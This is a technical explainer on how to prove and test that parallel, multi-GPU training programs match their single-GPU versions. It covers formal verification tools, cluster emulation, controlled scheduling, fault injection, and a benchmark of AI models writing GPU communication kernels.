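g(x) = f(x) for every input x

A proof tool can show that a parallel program matches the single-GPU one without running the full job. It needs a description of what each rank calculates and which ranks exchange data, and the description of a job for thousands of GPUs fits on one server. The tool works with algebra and exact numbers, so it doesn't need a threshold for harmless rounding differences.

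### A proof by hand

Suppose a layer multiplies a row of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, by a matrix of weights with a and b in its first row and c and d in its second. On a single GPU, the outputs are

y₁ = x₁a + x₂c
y₂ = x₁b + x₂d

Tensor parallelism can split this over two ranks. Rank 0 holds x₁ and the first row of weights, and computes x₁a and x₁b. Rank 1 holds x₂ and the second row, and computes x₂c and x₂d. An all-reduce adds the two lists position by position, so both ranks get y₁ = x₁a + x₂c and y₂ = x₁b + x₂d. This holds for all inputs and weights, because the argument didn't use any particular values.

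The same argument works for 8,192 ranks as well as for two. In a larger matrix product, each output is a longer sum of products. If every product belongs to exactly one rank, the all-reduce adds the same products as a single GPU would, but in different groups, and in exact arithmetic the grouping doesn't change the sum.

Now remove the all-reduce, so that rank 0 passes x₁a to the next layer in place of y₁. The proof would need

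x₁a = x₁a + x₂c

which is true only if x₂c is zero. If all the values are 1, rank 0 has 1 where the single GPU has 2. A test would miss the bug if the weights in the second row happened to start at zero, but the proof fails whatever the starting weights are.

The proof also fails if the all-reduce runs twice, because each rank then ends up with 2y₁ instead of y₁. The doubled all-reduce in DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the same mistake on eight ranks.

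*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives a more realistic example with four GPUs. GPUs 0 and 1 process one half of a batch, and GPUs 2 and 3 the other. In the backward pass, each GPU computes part of a gradient, and an all-reduce within each pair completes it. If a wrong setting turns the all-reduce off, every GPU keeps an incomplete gradient. If the all-reduce runs over all four GPUs instead of within each pair, it mixes gradients from the two halves of the batch. Either mistake violates an equation that the proof must establish.

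Such mistakes are common enough that it is worth proving a program has none. In the bug reports and code changes of the frameworks Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and nnScaler, Lu and colleagues found 79 bugs specific to dividing the work among GPUs, 26 of which involved communication operations.

### How TrainVerify checks a plan

TrainVerify compares two graphs. The first, the logical model, describes the calculation as if one GPU did all of it. The second, the execution plan, lists the operations and messages of every GPU in the parallel job. Both cover a complete training step, including the forward and backward passes of every micro-batch and the gradients that go to the optimizer.

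nnScaler produces both graphs. It takes code written for one GPU and works out how to split it. TrainVerify also keeps a record, called the lineage, of how each tensor in the plan relates to one in the logical model. A tensor in the plan can be a slice of the original, a copy of it, or a partial result that has to be added to others.

An equation for a whole model with 126 layers would be far too long to solve, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into stages at points where the lineage matches their tensors. For each stage, it assumes the inputs match and tries to prove that the outputs do. If every stage passes, the match holds from the first input to the last output. TrainVerify can check many stages at once because each stage relies only on earlier ones and because the whole plan is rejected if any stage fails.

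Within a stage, TrainVerify replaces the numbers with symbols and simplifies the two expressions to see whether they are the same. If that doesn't settle the question, it uses Z3, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations, to search for an input on which the two outputs differ. Z3 may find such an input, which gives the engineer a counterexample, or prove that none exists.

### Why small matrices are enough

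Even one stage can involve millions of numbers, so TrainVerify shrinks the tensors before checking it. This works because most operations in a model repeat one formula at regularly spaced positions. In a matrix product, for example, the output in row i and column j always combines row i of the first matrix with column j of the second.

Suppose one program computes output i from input 3i + 5 and the other computes it from input p·i + q, where p and q are unknown. If they read the same input for output 0, q must be 5. If they also read the same input for output 1, p + q must be 8, so p is 3. The two programs must then read the same input for output 1,000,000 too.

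Lu and colleagues proved more generally that if two programs apply a fixed formula at positions that follow such a linear rule, and agree on the first two positions in every dimension, they agree everywhere. For sums, agreement on two numbers extends by induction to a list of any length.

TrainVerify therefore keeps at least two entries in each dimension that matters. If eight ranks split a dimension of 16,384 entries, that dimension could shrink to 16, or two per rank. The number of ranks stays the same, so a plan for 8,192 GPUs still contains the operations of all 8,192, and TrainVerify can catch a wrong group of ranks that appears only in a layout of that size.

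The argument fails if a program changes its behaviour at a certain size. For example, the memory position that overflows with 2,049 ranks doesn't overflow in the shrunken version, because the slices are too short to reach the limit. Some operations, such as looking up a token in a table, don't follow the linear rule and need separate treatment.

Lu and colleagues generated the plans on a four-GPU machine and checked them on a server with a 32-core CPU and 1.34 TB of memory.

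| Model | GPUs in the plan | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 8,192 | 8.0 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 type, 16 billion | 128 | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 type, 236 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 2,048 | 9.0 hours |

The last plan took longest even though it uses a quarter as many GPUs as the largest one. Its stages needed so much memory that the server could check only 10 at a time instead of 30.

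Lu and colleagues tested TrainVerify on 14 real bugs from the three frameworks, recreating each in a plan for eight GPUs. TrainVerify rejected all 14 plans, each in under a minute. It also exposed new faults in nnScaler. In one, nnScaler split a text across GPUs but did not split the table of position codes to match, so each GPU processed its piece as if it were the beginning of the text.

TrainVerify requires someone to write a mathematical version of every operation a model uses, which took 32 hours for 40 operations. It also doesn't work directly with Megatron-LM, whose engineers write the parallel code by hand, because that code doesn't come with a graph and lineage.

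Sometimes the parallel program is meant to differ from the original. To reduce traffic, DeepSeek-V3 limits how many nodes a token's experts can be on, a rule the logical model doesn't have. Users can tell TrainVerify to ignore the rule during the check. The plan can then pass, but the proof doesn't cover the code that applies the limit.

### Scalify and e-graphs

*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes Scalify, which looks for a chain of rewriting rules that connects the two graphs. It stores the results in an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal into classes.

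In the two-rank example, call the inputs X and the weights W, so the single GPU computes Y = XW. Rank 0 computes P = X₁W₁, rank 1 computes Q = X₂W₂, and the all-reduce gives R = P + Q. The e-graph would grow like this:

1. The tool records that X consists of X₁ and X₂ side by side, and that W consists of W₁ on top of W₂.
2. A rule for matrices split in this way adds X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ to the class that contains Y.
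3. X₁W₁ is in the same class as P, and X₂W₂ is in the same class as Q, so P + Q joins Y's class.
4. R equals P + Q, so R joins the class too.

Y and R are now in the same class, which proves that they are equal. Without the all-reduce, rank 0's output would be P, and no valid rule could put P in Y's class. Applying a rule never removes expressions, so a rule applied early can't block a later one. The search ends when applying the rules adds nothing new.

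An e-graph for a whole model would not fit in memory, so Scalify works layer by layer and reuses its results for identical layers. It also records facts about all the pieces of a tensor at once, such as "these are partial sums of Y", instead of writing out each processor's calculation. As a result, its running time hardly depends on the number of processors.

Scalify verified the version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights in 2 minutes 37 seconds, on a six-core CPU with 16 GB of memory. The version with 8 billion weights took 48 seconds, and the one with 70 billion took 1 minute 40 seconds. Of two Mixtral mixture-of-experts models, one took about two minutes and the other about three.

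Zulkifli and colleagues write that TrainVerify takes days on the 405-billion-weight model, but Lu and colleagues report eight hours on a much larger machine. The two tools also did different jobs. Scalify checked graphs for running a finished model on 32 cores of Amazon's AI chips. These graphs had no backward pass, so there were no gradients to combine.

The researchers recreated 19 old bugs from several frameworks, and Scalify detected 17. The two it missed arose outside the graph. Twelve of the 17 involved a missing all-reduce, an unnecessary one, or a collective over the wrong group of processors.

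Scalify also found five new bugs in Amazon's software, including mistakes in how programs rearrange tensors. Such mistakes can leave a tensor with the right shape but the wrong contents. For example, a check of the shape alone can't distinguish between two ways of turning a table with rows 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 into one with three rows and two columns. Swapping rows and columns gives 1, 4; 2, 5; and 3, 6, while refilling the table in reading order gives 1, 2; 3, 4; and 5, 6.

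### Entangle and refinement

A correct parallel program doesn't always produce the original program's full output on one GPU. After a reduce-scatter, for example, each GPU has only a slice. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Two to Entangle*, therefore check for refinement rather than identical outputs. The parallel program refines the original if the original's outputs can be rebuilt from the parallel ones just by rearranging pieces and combining them with simple operations such as addition.

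Their example adds a subtraction to the matrix product. The original program computes C = AB and then F = C − E. In the parallel version, two ranks each compute a partial product, C₁ or C₂. A reduce-scatter adds these and gives each rank half of the sum, D₁ or D₂. Each rank then subtracts its half of E to get F₁ or F₂.

A tool called Entangle goes through the original program one operation at a time. It first finds that C equals both C₁ + C₂ and D₁ joined to D₂. From the second equality, it works out that F is F₁ joined to F₂. This formula is the proof, which an engineer can read. If Entangle can't find a formula for an operation, it stops and names that operation.

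Without a limit on what the formula may contain, a parallel program that merely returned its inputs would pass, because the formula could perform the entire computation.

Even with this limit, Entangle can fail to detect a missing collective. If the all-reduce were removed from the program in the hand proof, Entangle could still rebuild y₁ by adding the two ranks' outputs, so it would accept the program as a refinement even though rank 0 has the wrong number. Users can prevent this by stating the formula they expect, such as "rank 0's output is y₁". Entangle needed such a statement to catch three of the nine real bugs in Wang and colleagues' tests, and all three involved a missing step to combine values from different ranks.

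Another of the nine bugs came from ByteDance. A program split the text into X₁ and X₂ and should have copied the experts' weights to both ranks, but it split the weights into A₁ and A₂. The ranks therefore computed X₁A₁ and X₂A₂, and neither computed X₁A₂ or X₂A₁. The results had the expected sizes, so checking the sizes would not have caught the bug. Entangle detected all nine bugs and was the first to find one of them.

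Entangle took 10 to 245 seconds to check GPT, Qwen2, Llama 3 and a ByteDance model on a 16-core CPU. The tests were much smaller than TrainVerify's, covering one to eight layers, with each kind of parallelism splitting the work two to eight ways. For all but the ByteDance model, they covered only the forward pass. The tests left out data and pipeline parallelism because the software that extracts graphs from PyTorch programs couldn't capture them.

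Wang and colleagues write that splitting the work two ways was enough to find most bugs, and that splitting it further revealed no new ones. This suggests that most mistakes in dividing a model appear with only a few ranks, although tests on at most eight ranks can't rule out others that appear only at 1,000.

Entangle can reject a correct program, for instance if an engineer has merged several operations in the parallel version but not in the original. Wang and colleagues saw no such false alarms. Approving an incorrect program would be worse, and this could happen if one of the rules used in the proof is false. Engineers wrote most of the rules in Entangle and Scalify by hand.

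### Comparing implementations from different frameworks

All three tools treat the single-GPU program as correct. If its programmer misunderstood the model, the parallel version can match it and still be wrong. Comparing two independently written programs can expose such mistakes, but the programs may use different operations and store their weights differently, so rules written for splitting a model across GPUs often don't apply.

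*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool that creates the rules it needs. Emerge compares models in Hugging Face's Transformers library with the same models in vLLM, a program for running trained models quickly. It runs both versions on the same input and looks for places where their intermediate numbers match. It then proposes a general rule that would explain each match, and adds the rule to an e-graph if it can confirm it.

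Emerge uses Z3 to prove simple rules, for example that cutting a row of 1,536 numbers into pieces of 512 is the same as cutting it into three equal pieces. Z3 can't analyse an attention routine whose inner workings aren't in the graph, so Emerge tests rules about such routines on random inputs. If the tests miss a difference, Emerge may accept a false rule and rely on it. Its conclusion that two models are equivalent can therefore rest partly on testing.

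Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs, compared with seven for TTrace. It also found eight new problems, which developers confirmed. In one, vLLM's version of the Phi model left out a normalisation step. Checking a correct pair of programs took from 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 to 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion weights. Emerge only covers programs that run trained models, so it can check that a reference has the right forward pass, but not the gradient communication in training.

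### Proving a collective correct

TrainVerify, Scalify and Entangle also assume that an all-reduce adds up the numbers from all ranks. This is easy to prove for the ring algorithm.

In a ring of N GPUs, each travelling sum starts with one GPU's number and gains another at each hop. It would return to its starting GPU only at hop N, so after N − 1 hops it includes all N numbers exactly once. The remaining hops only copy the total.

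This proves the algorithm correct for any number of GPUs, but NCCL's code also splits the data among channels, moves it through buffers and reuses those buffers for later pieces. The proof assumes that each message arrives intact and that no GPU overwrites a number before its neighbour has read it. To prove the code correct, someone would have to show that it meets those conditions under every possible timing.

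Lu and colleagues leave such questions to other tools. They mention dl2, which looks for communication deadlocks in deep-learning jobs, and GPUVerify and GKLEE, which check programs that run on a GPU.

### The gap between the plan and the run

A job can follow a correct execution plan and still fail. For example, two ranks can deadlock if they start the same two all-reduces in opposite orders. A graph of the calculation allows both orders if neither all-reduce needs the other's result.

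The plan may also differ from the code that runs. TrainVerify reads nnScaler's plan before nnScaler turns it into a program, so it would miss a mistake in that last step. In one harmless case, TrainVerify found gradients in a plan that some operations used but none produced, yet the final program was correct because PyTorch handled those gradients in its own way. TrainVerify also has to recreate some calculations that nnScaler keeps outside the graph, such as the overall size of the gradients, so the proof applies to the recreated version of them.

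Each assumption leaves out a different kind of bug.

| Assumption | Bugs left out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The graph matches the program that runs | Mistakes in code outside the graph | Megatron-LM's gradient buffers, which Entangle's graph extractor couldn't see |
| Collectives return the right result | Bugs in NCCL or its derivatives | A memory position that overflows with 2,049 ranks |
| Operations run in a safe order | Races and deadlocks | The all-gather in ZeRO++ that started before a copy had finished |
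| Numbers are exact | Rounding errors | Weights stored in BF16 that lost most of their updates |
| No hardware fails | Faulty recovery code, wrong results from defective chips | A returning replica that makes the program divide by the wrong number |
| The single-GPU model is right | Mistakes shared by both versions | A normalisation step missing from both |
| One step represents the whole run | Faults in saving, resuming or running out of data | The rank at Samsung SDS that finished its data early |

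Scalify compares the number formats in the two graphs, and it caught an old bug in which an all-reduce used the wrong 16-bit format. But it doesn't calculate how rounding errors build up. The published results for Entangle and Scalify mostly cover forward passes, so an auditor can learn less about training from them than from TrainVerify's.

Each proof also covers only one layout. If a replica drops out after a failure, the remaining GPUs follow a different plan. TrainVerify could check the plans before and after the failure separately, but not the code that switches between them.

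### How much testing remains

Lu and colleagues accept these limits. They argue that verifying the whole stack would be impractical because it includes code that hardware companies don't publish and that changes quickly. The plan specifies how the GPUs divide the work, and the rest of the software only has to carry it out. Proving the plan correct therefore rules out a large class of bugs that would otherwise need testing.

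If a verified model still performs badly, developers can stop looking for a missing all-reduce, provided the graph is faithful to the program and the rules are right. Zulkifli and colleagues go further and write that developers can rule out software bugs and look for rounding errors or faulty hardware. That is too strong, because the limitations they list include races and errors outside the graph.

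A proof can greatly reduce the testing needed, because the tester can then check the collectives separately from the model, using whole numbers whose sum is easy to work out. Otherwise, the tester has to try each model with each combination of parallelism, and some combinations need hundreds of GPUs. Wen and colleagues run this kind of check on the same nodes and with the same network settings as the real job, because a faulty network plugin can make a job hang even when the framework's code is correct. They also use 100-step runs to look for faults that depend on the number and timing of collectives.

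A proof can replace a test on thousands of GPUs for checking how the work is divided, but not for checking the code that starts the job, moves the data and recovers from failures. The best-documented bugs that appear only on large clusters occurred in that code. For example, Meta's connection queue overflowed with more than 64,000 ranks before training began, which even a perfect execution plan would not have prevented.

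## Imitating a large cluster and its timing on a few machines

Most bugs in the code that starts a job, moves its data or recovers from a failure appear only when the code runs. A tester without a large cluster can still run much of that code by imitating the missing parts. Engineers call at least four ways of doing this "simulation", and they reveal different bugs.

| Method | What it does | Correctness bugs it can reveal |
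|---|---|---|
| Performance simulation | Predicts how long a job would take | Almost none |
| Emulation | Runs the real control code with imitation GPUs or ranks | Crashes, failures to start, wrong groups of ranks |
| Controlled scheduling | Makes events happen in a chosen order | Races and deadlocks |
| Fault injection | Makes something fail at a chosen moment | Mistakes in recovery code |

Some bugs appear only when a failure coincides with particular timing. Recovery code, for example, may go wrong only if a rank dies while its neighbours are at different steps, so the tester has to control both the failure and the order of events.

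### Predicting speed

A performance simulator estimates how fast a job would run on a cluster the user describes. Two of the best known, ASTRA-sim and SimAI, cover everything from dividing up the work to the events of a training step, according to *Simulating LLM training workloads for heterogeneous compute and network infrastructure* (2025).

Simulators vary widely in accuracy. *Charon* (2026) reports an error of 3.74 per cent in the total time of a large training task. Jia and colleagues found that SimAI's predictions for mixture-of-experts training were off by 77.2 per cent on average, though they were comparing it with a competing tool of their own. They attribute the error to idle time in the pipeline and operations in the expert layers that SimAI leaves out.

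Even a perfect prediction would reveal few correctness bugs, because these simulators work from a description of the job. If the description includes an all-reduce that the programmer forgot to write, the simulator includes its time in the prediction, which then looks normal.

Some newer tools start from the real training code. *Flint* (2026) makes PyTorch behave as if it were on a GPU cluster, using tensors that have a shape but no contents. *Maya* (Yarlagadda, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) intercepts a program's calls to the GPU, records them and skips the calculations. Skipping them works because their results rarely affect what a training program does next. Maya predicted running times to within 5 per cent. Either tool might expose a crash in the control code, but not a wrong gradient, because neither computes gradients.

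### Running NCCL on CPU servers

Meta needed to test NCCL's start-up with about 100,000 ranks without using 100,000 GPUs. Si and colleagues wrote imitations of the libraries NCCL uses to control the GPU and the network card, and made the operating system load those instead. NCCL's own code is unmodified, so it still opens connections between ranks, works out routes and sets up communicators, but it doesn't run any GPU programs or transfer gradients.

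One ordinary server can host 32 of these ranks, so 3,072 servers can host 98,304. The same number of real ranks would need 12,288 servers with eight GPUs each.

The emulation revealed the quadratic start-up calculations and also code that kept a CPU busy by constantly checking for data. Meta's engineers then used it to confirm that their fixes worked. Emulation suits these bugs because they depend on the number of ranks and on what their CPUs do. It would not reveal a bug in the way GPUs add numbers, at any scale.

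### PyTorch's fake process group

PyTorch includes a much simpler imitation that runs on one machine. PyTorch calls a communicator a process group, and a fake process group lets a single process act as, say, rank 5 of 8,192. The program can form its groups, split its tensors and call collectives, but no communication takes place. According to a comment in *fake_pg.py*, the fake group "would produce wrong results for every collective". It also can't reveal a hang, because the function in *FakeProcessGroup.hpp* that waits for a collective to finish returns immediately.

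The fake group is still useful for checks that don't need data. *SPMD types in TorchTitan* (Pawakapan, 2026) describes a type checker that uses it to check a multi-GPU layout on one device. The programmer labels tensors by how their values relate across ranks. Identical copies are "replicated", and results that the ranks still have to add up are "partial". For example, when two ranks split a matrix product, their outputs are partial until an all-reduce makes them replicated. If the program skips the all-reduce and passes the partial results to an operation that needs complete ones, the checker can report an error. The collective in the forward pass also determines the matching one in the backward pass, which leaves fewer places for gradient mistakes.

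PyTorch's *LocalTensor Tutorial* (2026) describes a tool that does use real values. One process holds every rank's piece of each tensor and applies each operation to all the pieces. The tool replaces collectives with ordinary arithmetic, so an all-reduce adds the pieces. The tester can compare the result with a single-device calculation, as the tutorial does for layouts of up to 24 ranks. This could expose a sum over the wrong group of ranks. But a single process calls each collective for all the ranks, so the tool is unsuitable for finding deadlocks in which two ranks call collectives in different orders.

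### Emulators with a few real GPUs

*Phantora* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) runs the real training framework in containers, each standing in for a GPU server. It replaces NCCL and the library that controls the GPU. It times each type of calculation once on a single real GPU, then moves a container's clock forward by that time whenever the container reaches that calculation. A network simulator supplies the time for each message. The tensors contain junk data, but Phantora tracks how much GPU memory the job would use and reports an error if it would run out.

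Jia and colleagues' tool, PrismLLM, keeps more of the real system. It first records what every rank does by running the ranks in turn on a few GPUs. When a rank reaches a collective, PrismLLM saves its state and gives the GPU to another rank. Once every rank in the group has reached the collective, a CPU carries it out and the ranks continue. Recording a 2,048-GPU job took about nine hours on 32 GPUs.

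The recording stage may interest an auditor more than the speed predictions it was built for. Every rank runs the original program with real values, so someone with 32 GPUs could in principle compare a step of a 2,048-GPU job with a trusted reference. That could expose a wrong group of ranks in the full-size layout. It would not test NCCL, because the CPU does the adding. Storing the paused ranks could take about 10 TB for 128 ranks with 80 GB each.

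Jia and colleagues also offer two shortcuts. If the user supplies plausible values for the messages, the ranks don't have to wait for one another, and the recording takes 64 minutes. If PrismLLM also records only one of the job's 64 copies of the model and reuses the result for the rest, the recording takes about one minute.

In the second stage, a few ranks run the real program on real GPUs, while other GPUs imitate their neighbours and replay the recorded messages. Most of the other ranks don't run at all, so an imitated neighbour has to supply their missing contributions. In the ring all-reduce on four GPUs, the numbers in the fourth position were 4, 40, 400 and 4000. If only GPUs 2 and 3 are real, the GPU imitating GPU 1 sends 4444 − 400 − 4000 = 44. GPU 2 then adds its 400 and GPU 3 adds its 4000, which gives the correct total of 4444.

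PrismLLM has emulated jobs of up to 8,192 GPUs using two eight-GPU servers. In tests against real jobs on up to 2,048 GPUs, its average error was 0.58 per cent for step time and less than 0.01 per cent for peak memory. It also reproduced out-of-memory crashes, and engineers used it to find code that kept temporary tensors in memory for too long.

The shortcuts and the replay assume some of what an auditor would want to check. PrismLLM assumes that every run performs the same operations in the same order and that all copies of the model behave alike. In the replay, the imitation ranks supply whatever values produce the expected total, so a mistake by one of the missing ranks would not appear.

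*A Distributed View from a Single GPU* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes RankLens, which needs only one GPU. It runs a single real rank and, whenever that rank calls a collective, supplies a result recorded during an earlier run on the full cluster. The rank really runs its program and does its calculations, so a programmer can stop the program at any line and inspect the numbers. In tests with jobs of 8 to 64 GPUs, the predicted time per step was within 5 per cent of the real one. An outsider could examine a failure this way, but only if the cluster's owner had recorded it.

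All these tools bypass at least part of the network. *Cnuas* (Janjua, O'Connell and Penica, 2026) instead imitates the network card and the switch, so that a program's messages pass through a driver and the standard networking library. Cnuas uses its own driver, so it would not reveal a bug in a manufacturer's driver. It also doesn't reproduce the timing of real hardware, and its imitation GPU is an early prototype.

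### Controlling the order of events

In an ordinary test, events occur in whatever order the machines produce. A controlled scheduler chooses the order, so a tester can try an order that is rare on real hardware and repeat it if the test fails.

Supercomputer programmers have long had tools for checking programs that use MPI, their message-passing standard. One, MUST, checks a single run for calls that break MPI's rules and for ranks that wait for one another in a circle. Another, ISP, controls the run. When a rank can receive a message from any sender, ISP reruns the program with each possible sender in turn.

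Suppose ranks 0 and 1 each do a calculation and then send a message to rank 2, which accepts whichever arrives first. If c₀ and c₁ are the calculations and s₀ and s₁ the arrivals of the messages, there are six possible orders:

| Rank 0's message arrives first | Rank 1's message arrives first |
|---|---|
| c₀, s₀, c₁, s₁ | c₁, s₁, c₀, s₀ |
| c₀, c₁, s₀, s₁ | c₀, c₁, s₁, s₀ |
| c₁, c₀, s₀, s₁ | c₁, c₀, s₁, s₀ |

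The calculations don't affect each other, so swapping them changes nothing. It also doesn't matter whether rank 1 calculates before or after rank 0's message arrives. Such swaps can turn any order in a column into any other in that column, so a checker needs to run only one order from each column, a technique called partial-order reduction.

The saving grows quickly. If eight ranks each take three steps, the number of orders is

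24! / (3!)⁸ ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁷

Trying them all at one per second would take nearly 12 billion years. If only the order in which the eight final messages arrive matters, there are 8! = 40,320 cases, which would take about 11 hours to try.

In NCCL, a receive always specifies its sender, so this choice doesn't arise. But the order in which each GPU starts its collectives can matter, as in the deadlock with two all-reduces, A and B. If each of eight GPUs has room for only one all-reduce at a time and can start with either, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations. The job finishes if all eight start with the same one, and deadlocks in the other 254 combinations. If the ranks are interchangeable, only the number that start with A matters, which leaves nine cases to try. An ordinary test might never trigger the deadlock, because identical GPUs running the same program usually make the same choice.

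For larger programs, even the reduced number of orders is too high to try them all. *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025) notes that random exploration tends to work better than systematic exploration at scale, and that Amazon and Microsoft use such methods. Some random methods come with a guarantee. With PCT, for example, the chance of finding a bug in one run is at least

1 / (n × kᵈ⁻¹)

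where n is the number of threads, k is the total number of steps and d is the number of ordering conditions the bug needs. With eight threads, 1,000 steps and two conditions, the chance is at least 1 in 8,000, so 24,000 runs would find the bug with about 95 per cent probability.

An AI agent can also choose which orders to try. In *REINS* (Zhang, 2026), an agent reads the program, guesses where a bug might be and tells the scheduler which orders would trigger it. REINS found six new bugs in real projects, and the developers have confirmed three of them.

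Deterministic simulation testing applies the same idea to a whole distributed system. *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025) describes a version for spacecraft, in which the software of all the spacecraft runs in one process on one computer and a single scheduler controls the order of events. It can add pseudorandom delays to messages, and rerunning a test with the same delays reproduces it exactly. Simulated time can also pass faster than real time, so testing a ten-minute timeout can take less than ten minutes.

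The simulated clock can cause false timeouts, though. *Time Semantics and Liveness Artifacts in Adversarial Consensus Simulation* (2026) treats message order and the passage of time as things a tester should control separately. If a simulator advanced its clock one second per message, holding one rank back for 600 messages would set off PyTorch's ten-minute watchdog, even though those messages might take less than a second on a real cluster.

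GPUs and network cards make this harder. The spacecraft software handles one event at a time, returning control to the scheduler after each. An NCCL collective runs as a program on the GPU, where many threads read and write memory while the network card delivers data. A scheduler on the CPU can't control the order in which these happen. It can control when each GPU program launches, which is enough to force the deadlock above. It could also have exposed the race in ZeRO++ by delaying the copy that the all-gather should have waited for.

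A tester can save a GPU's state between operations and restore it later, but Jia and colleagues write that saving and restoring an 80 GB GPU whose memory is nearly full can take more than two minutes. Doing this once for each of the 40,320 cases would take at least 56 days. The tester can instead replace the GPU with a software model that the scheduler can pause anywhere, but then the test covers the model's behaviour, which may differ from the GPU's.

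### Injecting faults

To test recovery code, a tester can kill a process, delay a message or make a library call return an error. Emulation makes this easier: Meta's imitation network library, for example, could report a failure on the 500th transfer of a chosen rank. Si and colleagues say their emulation is important for reproducing failures at scale, but they don't describe such a test.

A small system has few enough failure cases to test them all. Suppose three copies of a model, each on two GPUs, add up their gradients with a ring all-reduce. Each GPU sends four messages, so it can fail at five points: before the first message, between any two, or after the last. Six GPUs with five points each give 30 tests. If the other GPUs take 60 seconds to notice a failure, the tests need about half an hour of waiting. Testing two failures in the same all-reduce adds 15 pairs of GPUs with 25 combinations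 of failure points each, or 375 tests, which would take a little over six hours. The tester would then have to repeat some of these tests with the surviving GPUs at different steps.

In a real job on two GPUs, Wang, Zhang and Liu replaced one number in rank 1's gradients with "not a number" and recorded what rank 0 received from the all-reduce. Rank 0 then updated its 577 weights, and one of them became "not a number" too. When RankLens replayed the recording on a single GPU, the same weight was affected and the other 576 matched exactly. A programmer could follow the bad value through rank 0's code, although the replay would not show why rank 1 had produced it.

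Jia and colleagues tested faults that slow machines down, rather than faults that produce wrong numbers. They included faulty servers in real jobs on 1,024 and 2,048 GPUs, measured how long each operation took, and gave those times to PrismLLM. It predicted the time per training step with an average error of 0.65 per cent.

Both experiments accurately reproduced the effects of a fault, but neither tested recovery code, because the jobs carried on with a bad number or at a slower speed. Meta's deliberate hangs tested a diagnostic tool, not recovery code.

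### Three hard cases

Meta's CPU emulation revealed a bug in which a connection queue overflows with more than 64,000 ranks. The other emulators probably would have missed it, because the fake process group doesn't communicate, Phantora replaces NCCL, and PrismLLM starts only the ranks that its real GPUs need.

A tester could also reproduce the overflow on one machine by lowering the queue's maximum length, which Linux lets an administrator set. With a maximum of eight, a few dozen processes could overflow the queue while the coordinating process was busy. But the tester would have to suspect the queue first, whereas Meta's engineers came across the problem while using the emulation to study start-up times.

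Suppose a GPU program has a race in which one thread can overwrite a number in a buffer before another has read it. Meta's emulation would miss the race because it runs no GPU programs. PrismLLM runs real GPU programs on a few GPUs, so the race could happen there by chance, but most of the data is arbitrary, so a wrong number might go unnoticed.

Analysing the GPU program itself is more promising. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) presents a method that runs the program with symbols in place of numbers, and proves that any race the method reports is real. If some order of running the threads leads to a deadlock, the method will find a deadlock or a race in whichever order it tries, so it needs to try only one. For a collective, the analysis would also need assumptions about when other GPUs and the network card write to the buffer.

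In Meta's multi-building cluster, the links between buildings can carry only about 36 per cent of what the GPUs could send at once, so they clog if many ranks send too much at the same time. Distance adds to the problem, because the longer a message takes to arrive, the more data a sender must have in transit to keep the link full.

Jia and colleagues say PrismLLM can't show congestion caused by all of a job's traffic. Phantora's network simulator would probably show a slowdown from this congestion, because it divides each link's capacity among the messages that share it. But it calculates average flows and doesn't run the code that decides how much data to send. Other simulators, such as ns-3, model the network's protocols in more detail. Existing platforms were not designed for synchronised collectives over long-distance links, so *ScaleAcross* (2026) presents an emulation framework for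 training across several data centres.

A tester who knows the network's layout and what each rank sends can use imitation to predict roughly how much congestion will slow a job. Predicting how real switches behave when overloaded is harder. A correctness test may not need that prediction, because delaying messages between a few ranks is enough to check whether the code still works when data arrives late.

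Knowing what share of production bugs these methods catch in advance would help in judging them. Si and colleagues list problems that their emulation revealed, but they don't compare them with the bugs that engineers first found on real GPUs. *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares training simulators using measurements of 23 model settings, but it scores how well the tools predict speed and choose settings, not how many bugs they find.

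## What AI systems have written, and how the code was checked

AI systems now write two layers of communication code: the programs that move data between GPUs, as NCCL usually does, and the training frameworks that determine when to call a collective and on which ranks. In benchmarks of the data-moving code, a model writes a short program and a script runs it on a few GPUs. For frameworks, *ForgeTrain* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote whole training engines, which then trained small language models.

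A program can pass its tests and still be wrong on the same GPUs, because the tests may have missed an input or an order of events that makes it fail. Even if it is correct on 16 GPUs, it can be wrong on 16,000. Showing that a program is correct at the tested scale therefore takes more evidence than showing that it passed its tests, and showing that it is correct at production scale takes still more.

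### ParallelKernelBench

Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (June 2026) has 87 problems from codebases such as Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. Each starts with a working program that uses PyTorch and NCCL. An AI model has to replace it with a GPU program, called a kernel, that reads and writes other GPUs' memory directly over NVLink. The original program is the trusted reference for checking the new one.

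| Model | Correct, one attempt | Correct, best of three | Correct and faster than the original, one attempt | Correct and faster, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 36 | 22 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 30 | 12 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 31 | 12 | 20 |
| GLM-5.1 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these scores show what AI could do in mid-2026 and probably understate what it can do now.

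The results depended heavily on the type of problem. Gemini 3 Pro solved nine of the 12 problems on context parallelism, which splits a long text across GPUs, in three attempts. None of the six models solved more than three of the 17 problems on tensor parallelism or two of the nine on data parallelism. All six failed the only problem on pipeline parallelism, but one problem is too few to judge how well they write pipeline code.

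The weaker models mostly wrote code that didn't compile, while the stronger ones more often wrote code that compiled but then deadlocked or gave wrong numbers. Together AI attributes this to difficulty in working out which rank holds which data and in what order the collectives must run.

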